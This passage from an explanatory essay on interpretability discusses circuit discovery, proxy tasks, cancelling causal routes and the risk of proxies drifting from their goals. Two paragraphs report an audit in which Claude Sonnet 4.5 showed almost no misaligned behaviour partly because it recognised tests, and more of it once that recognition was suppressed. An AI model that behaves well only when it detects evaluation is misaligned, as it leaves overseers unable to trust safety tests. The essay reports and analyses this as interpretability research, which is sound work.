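One graph can also hide several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples from two tasks that a model handles differently. Standard methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms, with circuit faithfulness comparable to that of separate circuits. The paper also found that circuits for variants of a single task sometimes transferred poorly, the opposite of what Makou and colleagues found for token frequency. A shared graph or task name therefore doesn't establish a shared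 mechanism.

The size of a circuit's parts also affects what it reveals. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but overlapped heavily with circuits for other tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A circuit of whole components can suffice for a behaviour while revealing little about what distinguishes that behaviour from others.

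### Judging a graph by its uses

A complete graph may be unnecessary if an incomplete one is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, tests with a clear result that should indicate progress towards a larger goal. On this view, a graph that helps predict or steer behaviour is valuable whatever it omits.

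The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests for this.

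Proxy tasks can also expose mistaken beliefs. The DeepMind team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was largely false. The team learned more from such tests than from months of improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations.

The pragmatic reply is right about predicting the effect of a single edit. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ affects $X_3$ by two routes that cancel. A graph that omits the arrow $X_1 \to X_3$ but gives the total effect as zero still correctly predicts that steering $X_1$ leaves $X_3$ unchanged, because the result of steering depends only on the total effect.

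The cancellation matters when another part of the network changes. Suppose further training weakens the coefficient from $X_2$ to $X_3$ from −0.5 to −0.4. The total effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ rises from 0 to $1 + 2 \times (-0.4) = 0.2$, although neither $X_1$ nor its direct link has changed. Someone who knew about both routes could have predicted this and would know to repeat the test after training, but a graph that records only the old total effect doesn't show that it could change.

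The Sonnet example shows another limit, on what a null result can establish. The rise to 8% is a positive finding, and it stands even if the researchers missed most of the ways the model recognises a test. It would still need a control, such as subtracting unrelated directions, to rule out that the edit itself caused the misbehaviour. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been well behaved or might still have recognised the tests by another route. The edit only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the rate without any recognition could be higher than 8%.

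Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. This objection matters little when researchers can test a tool in the setting where they will use it, but much more for a claim that a model is safe in situations nobody can test in advance.

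*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic shift, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal it stands for. This could happen in circuit discovery if the proxy rewards small graphs that predict the effects of single ablations. The search could then leave out a backup, or two links that offset each other, without lowering its score.

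A better proxy could reward a graph for including these links by scoring how well it predicts the effects of joint interventions that researchers didn't use to build it. A graph that treats the name movers and their backups as independent would fail this test, because removing them together does far more damage than their separate effects predict.
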